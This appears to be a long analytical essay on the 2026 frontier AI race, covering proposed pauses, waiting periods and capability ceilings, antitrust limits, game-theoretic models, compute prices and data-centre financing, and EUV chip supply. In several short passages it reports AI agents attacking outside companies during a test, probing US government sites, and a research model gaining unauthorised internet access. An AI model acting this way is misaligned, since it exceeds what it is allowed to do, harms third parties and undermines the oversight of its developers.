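A company that is T months ahead of a rival on the same path can pause development for T months before the rival catches up. This holds at any pace of research, though each month of a pause would allow more safety work once AI systems could do much of it. The leading American companies seem to be at most two or three months apart, so none of them could pause for longer than that without losing its place.

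The blogger Nicholas Decker sees this as a reason to keep going. In a post sponsored by Mechanize, *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and take greater risks. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has defended a similar plan as a fallback. Under that plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use the lead to make it safer before releasing it.

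Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, objects to that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to an open bid for dominance, because both begin with the supposed good side accelerating. Alexander replies that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

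A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use it up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The lottery model suggests that when a leader slows down, the contest becomes close again and both companies have reason to spend more.

One advantage of a level race is that the companies limit each other's power. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also write that competition helps prevent a concentration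 of power. But this protection lasts only as long as the companies stay level, and it does little to protect people outside them if all the companies become extremely powerful together.

### Proposals to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement published by employees of several frontier developers, gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed it, valued the statement for creating common knowledge. A company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it needs to know that they feel the same way.

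In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI systems do what people intend. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal for outside evaluators.

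His November essay turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators access. The law could also stop companies from training models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. The most original element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own.

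A fixed waiting period restrains an intelligence explosion much more than ordinary progress, provided that companies can't avoid it by splitting a large improvement into many small ones. OpenAI's record-setting models came about six weeks apart in early 2026. If each model needed its predecessor's help from the start, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by a third, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 2.4 to 3.1 times as long. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model. But if automation cut the cycle to one week, even a 14-day wait would triple it.

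The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary version almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, so six waits of 14 days would delay this by only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept the longer wait whether or not its rivals do.

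Altman and Brockman published a different plan on November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

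A waiting period slows every company and leaves the leader roughly as many months ahead as before, so a company that is slightly ahead should prefer it. A ceiling on capability stops the leader and lets its rivals catch up, so a company that is slightly behind should prefer the ceiling. When companies are nearly level and unsure who is ahead, neither plan clearly favours any of them, which may make a compromise easier.

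A ceiling needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week before the plan appeared. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

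A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at practice tasks. This training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

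### Objections from politics and law

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit themselves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors, but they could still hold back a company that was about to overtake Anthropic. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

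The companies may not be free to agree to slow down by themselves. Antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and a joint promise to hold back better products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), he argued that fear of an antitrust case could deter companies even from joint safety tests. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

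*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four increasingly binding arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could hire one auditor to test all their models and promise to stop together if any model failed. Or the law could require the tests and the pause. The shared auditor most directly addresses the problem of level rivals, because a company whose model failed would not fall behind the others. But it is an agreement among competitors, so it faces the antitrust problem that a legal requirement would avoid.

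An American law would not cover China. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going, the Americans could therefore delay by at most about a year in total before losing their lead. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* still argues that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's own slowdown scenario starts with an international agreement.

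Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disagree about how urgent a treaty is. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that research will accelerate explosively on existing chips within three years. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% and considers it too early to pause. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later. Trump and President Xi Jinping made a start in September by agreeing to share information about AI dangers. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

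### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has paused some of its training at least twice without waiting for its rivals. Altman said its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. These may be the same pause, since Condon counts a September pause as the second in three months.

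The September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause, the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

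Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Any disadvantage is hard to see in public results. Eleven days of progress at the usual rate add less than half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by mid-November OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic again. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September the company was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers.

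Anthropic has since accepted a longer delay. Parekh reports that it has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. At its recent pace, Anthropic would gain nearly three index points in six weeks, a substantial amount between rivals this close. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed.

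None of these pauses clearly lasted longer than the gap between the leading companies. Companies may pause only for as long as they can keep their place, or they may have needed only a few weeks to fix the problems they had found. This evidence therefore can't show how a company would act if safety required a six-month pause.

### Whether being level makes an agreement easier

An agreement to slow down is more attractive when companies are level, because none of them has to give up a lead. But a company can then move ahead by cheating only a little. The lottery model can show which effect is stronger. Suppose each of two level companies can either race, by spending 25% of the prize, or slow down, by spending half as much. The table gives one company's expected gain as a share of the prize.

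| | Its rival races | Its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| The company slows down | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Each company gains more by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet both would be better off if they both slowed down, since each would keep its even chance of winning and save money. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the contest happens only once, both companies race.

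An agreement to slow down can hold if the contest repeats and cheating restarts the race. A company level with its rival then gains 0.04 of the prize once by cheating and loses 0.125 in every later round, so it does better to keep the agreement if it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. If one company is four times as effective as the other, the leader needs to value each round only a tenth as much as the one before, but the follower needs to value it two fifths as much, because the follower gains more by cheating and loses less when the race resumes. An agreement needs both companies, so in a repeated contest it is easier to maintain between level rivals.

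Full automation could remove the later rounds in which a rival could punish cheating. At the ordinary pace of progress, a company could catch up with one good release after its rival had cheated unnoticed for three months. At ten times that pace, the cheat might be too far ahead to fear punishment. Level companies can therefore agree more easily before they automate research than during the acceleration that may follow. They also need a way to catch a cheat within weeks. Evaluators working inside the companies could help, as could the options Chan and colleagues suggest for pausing particular research jobs in data centres. Both require companies to reveal more about their work. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that makes a race more dangerous if no agreement follows.

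Paul Christiano has another reason for acting early. According to Patel, he gives about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. He thinks slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be costly and painful. He proposes pausing algorithmic progress until security improves. Companies would have a reason to pause even if they did not trust each other, because each wants to prevent theft of its own work. But the first company to secure itself could resume first, so the pause would still need a common security standard.

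Someone also has to move first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its work on capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating every detail with its rivals. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supports stopping alone for the simpler reason that people building something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's later delay did not overlap, so neither company has yet shown that it will stop because the other has.

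Even a successful agreement might do little to reduce chip orders. Neither Amodei's five principles nor the limits that Altman and Brockman propose would cap the amount of compute a company may buy. During a waiting period, a developer could keep using its chips to run experiments with older models. If a pause covered only algorithmic progress, extra compute would be the main way left to build a better model. Data centres already under construction would continue to open, so a company could end a long pause with far more compute than it had at the start. A company that expected the limits to loosen, or its rivals to break them, would have good reason to keep ordering chips.

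## How rivalry for computing power raises prices and funds construction

A developer that wants more compute can outbid the users of existing chips, or it can order new chips and a building to put them in. Outbidding works within weeks but doesn't increase the world's total compute. Anthropic did this when it rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes xAI. Ordering new capacity increases the total, but only after a long wait.

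In practice, bidding up prices and funding construction are hard to separate. High rents for existing chips give companies a reason to build more, while an order for new capacity may only take another buyer's place in the queue. Amazon's cloud division says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). If one developer outbids another for Amazon's 2028 capacity, total capacity grows only if Amazon responds by building more than it had planned.

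### Why prices rise first

The supply of compute in any month is roughly the stock of chips already installed. Owners can increase supply a little by keeping old chips in service or leaving fewer idle. Beyond that, higher demand raises the price until some users give up their chips, starting with those who earn the least from them.

How far the price rises depends on two elasticities. Let s be the percentage by which supply grows when the price goes up by 1%, and d the percentage by which buyers cut back. If buyers want D times as much compute as before at the old price, then

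price rises by a factor of D^(1/(s + d))

compute in use rises by a factor of D^(s/(s + d))

Suppose two developers that together use 30% of the world's compute automate their research in the same month, and each wants twice as many chips at the current price. Total demand rises by 30%, so D is 1.3. If the elasticity of supply, s, is 0.1 and the elasticity of demand, d, is 0.5, the price rises by 55% and the amount of compute by less than 5%. A few years later, when builders have had time to respond, s might be 2. The price would then be only 11% higher than without the extra demand, and the amount of compute 23% higher. These elasticities are illustrative, but with almost any plausible values the price rises sharply at first, then falls as more compute is built.

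Chip rents jumped in early 2026, and economists at the Federal Reserve found that prices had also risen in industries that directly supply data centres, such as memory chips (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Part of any extra spending therefore pays suppliers more for what they would have made anyway, and they may or may not invest the profit in new plants.

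### What a megawatt costs and what it earns

The fullest public account of prices comes from Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, who was interviewed in August 2026 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He says a megawatt of computing capacity usually costs a developer $10–15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year in revenue per megawatt, and SpaceX has rented out capacity at $25–40 million per megawatt a year.

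News reports and company filings make the SpaceX prices believable. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to Forkast, or about $100,000 per chip per year. At $40 million per megawatt per year, that would buy 276 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. A recent Nvidia chip uses roughly that much, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Anthropic's contract is for $1.25 billion a month, which would buy 600 megawatts at $25 million per megawatt per year. Colossus 1 would supply a little over half of that if its chips use about as much power as OpenAI's did in late 2025. Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would have to supply the rest, which is plausible for a site of that size.

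Together, however, these two contracts cover less than a gigawatt, in a year when Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts. The premium price applies to a small amount of compute that was available immediately. SemiAnalysis puts the price of such large, immediately available blocks at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, but SemiAnalysis is Patel's own firm, so its figure is not an independent check on his claims.

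The other two figures can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. At $10–15 million per megawatt a year, its $5.6 billion of compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 would pay for 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts, which is roughly consistent with Patel's estimate that the company began the year with slightly less than two. For the first half of the year, total compute expense was $8.945 billion on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 40% of that compute served customers, each megawatt serving them brought in $46–68 million a year, a range that includes Patel's $50 million.

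Such margins are new. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers therefore rose from about $1.10 in early 2025 to $6.80 in early 2026. OpenAI's results for 2025 look more like Anthropic's earlier figure. It took in $13.07 billion against total costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that reached the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats these figures as reported, not filed.

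Patel also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026, and that their share of new compute will reach half by the end of 2027. The 30% looks slightly high by his own numbers. He expects each company to grow from just under two gigawatts to five or six, as do the forecasts that Epoch AI cites. Together the two companies would then add six to eight gigawatts, or 21–27% of his total of 30 gigawatts. He may be measuring compute in calculations instead of watts, which would raise the share of any company that gets the newest chips.

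Competition should close the gap between $13 million and $50 million. If a developer can earn $50 million from a megawatt, its rivals should keep bidding until compute costs nearly that much. Dylan Patel expects this to happen slowly and unevenly. Memory makers have raised their prices fast, while the chip manufacturer TSMC has raised its own slowly. He thinks the two developers would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's new compute in 2028. But he expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million at the end of 2027 because of how builders finance it.

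### How a contract becomes a data centre

A typical cloud company can't pay for a large data centre itself. As Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it first needs a customer to commit to renting the capacity for years. It then borrows against the promised payments and starts building. The company and its customer therefore agree on the rent long before the chips are installed, and that rent covers the cost of construction plus a decent margin. A customer that can wait two years doesn't have to pay today's market rent for the same chips.

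A 100-megawatt site shows why lenders insist on the contract. Patel estimates that the servers and networking cost $40–50 million per megawatt, or about $4.5 billion for the site, not counting the building and the power plant. At $13 million per megawatt, the rent is $1.3 billion a year. If the builder borrows $3.6 billion at 7% and repays it over five years, it owes $878 million a year, which leaves $422 million of the annual rent for electricity, staff, the building and profit. The loan is reasonably safe if the customer must pay for all five years, but if the customer could leave on 90 days' notice, the lender could count on only about $325 million in rent.

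Anthropic's commitments appear to fit this account. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts seven infrastructure deals at $630 billion, including $441 billion (70%) that the company can't cancel. Other estimates from the same filing range from Forlini's $542–567 billion to Mowshowitz's roughly $800 billion, depending on which chip purchases and leases they include. Companies that own data centres make such commitments too. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, including equipment and energy, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*).

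SpaceX's contract with Anthropic runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). A lender would be unlikely to accept such a contract as security, but SpaceX didn't need it to serve as security because it had already built the site for its own use.

A company that builds before it has a customer can offer chips during a shortage, and it can keep them for its own models if the bids are too low. A builder that needs a signed customer to get its loan can do neither. This difference explains much of the gap between $13 million and $40 million. Ignoring running costs, SpaceX would earn back $45 million of equipment in little more than a year at the higher price, compared with three and a half years at the lower one. Dylan Patel names Meta as the other company building on this scale ahead of demand.

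Building early is also risky. Forkast reports that 95% of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting out chips and that its AI division still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter. Meta has spread some of the risk. Fitzgerald reports that it is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

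Buyers face the opposite gamble. Anthropic bought compute cautiously at first because Amodei worried that revenue might not grow at the pace he had planned for. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel put the usual rent at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt and thought Anthropic would need well over five gigawatts by the end of 2026. When revenue grew rapidly, the company had to rent from SpaceX at no less than twice that price. If revenue had fallen short, the same caution might have saved the company. A developer that expects both itself and its rivals to automate research soon has a stronger reason to order early, since it would otherwise be looking for chips at the same time as everyone else.

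The 90-day clause would matter more than it does now if SpaceX had also automated its research, because SpaceX might then want its chips back, and Anthropic would lose them within three months. A developer level with its rivals therefore has reason to order new capacity or own its chips. Anthropic has started buying chips for some data centres that other companies operate, though its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully.

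Rivalry over existing chips can still fund new ones. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to develop every site it can and bring it online as fast as possible, because rents are so high. That would fit premise 4, since a bidding war would have led to construction. But a high rent on a 90-day contract mainly helps companies that can build with their own money or credit. Other companies rely on a customer's promise to pay for years to get a data centre started.

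### Customers or research

Dylan Patel estimates that a leading developer has so far used about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for training the models it releases, and 40% for serving customers. The training share is small because even a large run uses few of the developer's chips at once. He says Anthropic's pre-training of Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had around two gigawatts.

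His 40% matches Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but the share seems to have fallen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which was 27% of its compute expense. The two figures may not cover quite the same things, since one comes from press reports and the other from Anthropic's accounts, but Dean did forecast that the share would fall at a developer automating its research.

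Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the share of computing power used to serve customers would keep falling, even as each megawatt serving them earned more. Anthropic had added compute every month over the summer while its monthly revenue gains levelled off, and he concluded that the new chips had gone to research. Weaker demand would produce the same pattern, and Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. The financial accounts are better evidence for the shift because they record how much was spent on each use.

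High revenue per megawatt makes the shift possible. Suppose a developer pays rent of c per megawatt and earns v on each megawatt that serves customers. To pay for all its compute from revenue, it must use at least c/v of its capacity for customers, and somewhat more to cover salaries and other costs.

| Revenue per megawatt serving customers | Share needed at a rent of $13 million | At $25 million | At $40 million |
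|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 43% | 83% | Cannot cover its costs |
| $50 million | 26% | 50% | 80% |
| $100 million | 13% | 25% | 40% |

At the rents and revenues of 2026, a developer can use about three quarters of its compute for research and still break even. A bidding war would force it to use more of its compute to serve customers. If rent doubled to about $25 million and revenue stayed the same, it would need to use half its compute for customers to break even. Contracts signed earlier at lower prices would reduce this effect for a while, and a developer with long contracts would have an advantage over one that had to rent at the current price.

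A developer with automated researchers may value their work more than anything customers would pay. But each gigawatt it moves from customers to research costs it $50 billion a year in revenue, at $50 million per megawatt. If it kept serving customers instead, it could later use that revenue to rent nearly four gigawatts at $13 million per megawatt, or two at $25 million.

A developer that expects software progress to decide the contest within a year should move its chips to research at once. If it expects research to stall for lack of compute, it would do better to keep its customers and use the revenue to grow. A developer unsure which to expect would probably do some of both and watch its rivals closely.

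Savings let a developer exceed the limit for a year or two. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected its stock-market listing to raise about $100 billion more. Anthropic could give up $50 billion of revenue for two years and still have money left if its other income covered its contracts. Shareholders might object to the lost revenue. Dwarkesh Patel describes a company with 20 gigawatts that earns $100 billion from each gigawatt serving customers. Moving another 10% of its capacity into training would cost $200 billion a year, for research whose results investors might not see for some time.

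Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may not control the chips used for this, and so may be unable to switch them to research.

A developer's rivals also affect how much revenue it loses when it moves chips from serving customers to research. If only one developer does this, many of its customers will go to its competitor, which can spend the extra revenue on compute. If two leading developers do it at the same time, AI services become scarce and their prices rise. In the extreme case where customers' total spending on the two companies stays the same, both could halve the compute they use for customers without losing any revenue. In practice, Google, Meta and the sellers of open-weight models would take some of that business, so the two companies could free less compute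 without losing revenue. It would still be easier for evenly matched rivals to shift towards research together than for one to do it alone.

### How large the boom is

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion their plans implied in January. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. At Amazon, for example, the cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

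In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A more determined buyer with the same money could not have spent it on new capacity any sooner, because the data centres were not available.

Forecasts that cover more years are even larger. Dylan Patel expects about $11 trillion of capital expenditure between 2024 and 2029. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents work by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who projects a similar total, $10.3 trillion, but spread over two more years, from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP per year, a larger share of the economy than the booms in railways, highways and telecommunications.

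Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the AI boom. The spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output, leaving about 0.3%. The boom also raised share prices, which made households richer and more willing to spend, and this brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

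A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. That figure compares the growth of this investment with the growth of GDP, without considering what would have happened if there had been no boom. Furman pointed out at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would then have been lower, letting other industries grow more. His newer estimate tries to include such effects, but leaves out any gains in productivity. The Federal Reserve's model also tends to show small responses to any change, as Furman acknowledges in *What If?*, so the true effect may be larger.

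Data centres may also be displacing other projects. After adjusting for costs, spending on American non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, and factory construction fell by 22%. Higher interest rates are one likely reason, though Furman does not attribute the whole fall to AI. If builders are moving from factories to data centres, higher spending can speed up data-centre construction without waiting for the country to train more electricians, but that source of workers will run out.

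### What could stop the growth

Until recently the large technology companies could pay for most of this from their profits. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If their spending rises to $1 trillion in 2027, the increase alone will be more than four times that amount. Unless profits grow very quickly, the companies will have to borrow or sell shares. Meta is already selling $35 billion worth, according to Second Order by TKN.

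Dylan Patel's forecast requires more than $5 trillion of debt by 2029. He guesses that Meta, which has borrowed at 5–6%, would pay 8%, and that Anthropic might pay 20% for capacity it could not otherwise get. For the 100-megawatt site in the example, a rate of 20% would raise the yearly repayment from $878 million to $1.2 billion, nearly all of the $1.3 billion in rent. At a rent of $25 million per megawatt, the builder could easily afford the repayment. Expensive debt would therefore stop ordinary data centres well before it stopped those built for a developer willing to pay a premium. It would also hurt borrowers outside AI, and Patel expects them to press governments to intervene.

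Developers' willingness to pay a premium for computing power depends on having models that customers want. Patel argued in August that developers were holding back their best systems for safety reasons, and that their revenue per megawatt would therefore stall while cheaper competitors caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then, but Anthropic's current pause in general releases could have the same effect. The same could happen if a developer keeps its best models for its own research.

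The more ordinary danger is disappointing revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026, so quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 45%. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, and that demand for its products may be nearing saturation. The $441 billion in commitments it can't cancel equals six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its customers had committed about $10.8 billion to it as of June, according to Kahn, and many can leave with little or no notice.

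Investors can change their minds quickly. On July 23, 2026, the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in a day amid doubts about AI spending, the Chinese news service Yicai reported. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money by selling stock, and lenders also become more careful. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and to the gains in AI shares would reduce American growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point in the year after, well short of a recession.

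A collapse would leave the finished data centres standing, but their rents would fall. A developer that had kept its cash could take over the contracts of one that had spent too much, as buyers of bankrupt companies' assets often do. The survivor might then get the compute it needed for automated research for less than it would cost to build, while new construction stopped.

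## How fast chip production can grow, and who gets the chips

A contract for a gigawatt of capacity is of little use without chips to fill it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and three companies make most of the memory used with them. All of these companies are expanding, but expansion takes longer than the few months that might separate two developers in a race.

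### What a gigawatt of chips requires

Manufacturers print many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's advanced 3-nanometre process for the processors, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process for supporting chips, and 170,000 for memory.

Lithography machines print the circuits with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 layers, 20 of them printed with EUV, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt need 1.1 million passes through an EUV machine. The memory and the older chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore needs about three and a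 half machines running for a year. Together the machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion.

Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. The table simplifies by applying his figures for Rubin to all of this capacity, although other chips use different amounts. The last column adds the output that ASML now plans to his estimate of 250–300 EUV machines already in use.

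| Year | New AI capacity | 3-nanometre wafers | Memory wafers | EUV machines needed | EUV machines in place by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 1.7 million | 5.1 million | 105 | 315–365 |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 2.8 million | 8.5 million | 175 | 400–450 |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 3.9 million | 11.9 million | 245 | 510–560 |

On these numbers, AI's share of the world's EUV machines would rise from about a third to nearly half. Chips for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need the rest. The machines would therefore become the tightest limit only towards the end of the decade, as Patel also expects, while for now the main shortage is of factories to house them.

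### Mirrors and machines

Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make it give off light, which a series of mirrors directs onto the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine, by stacking many extremely thin layers of metal. A slight flaw in the layers or the curve ruins the mirror. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and Zeiss can't train new ones quickly. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

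Patel forecast in March that ASML would make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, and he repeated the figure of 100 in August. But in July ASML (2026) had put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass 100 two years earlier than Patel expected.

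By October, ASML expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028, and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

ASML has missed such targets before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* records an earlier plan for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, well above what ASML expects to make in 2026. The new plan may be easier to carry out, because the expansion to 2028 fits into existing buildings, according to Statementdog's transcript of ASML's July earnings call (2026). The figures leave out ASML's newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns. Intel already uses them for some layers of one processor,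 ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

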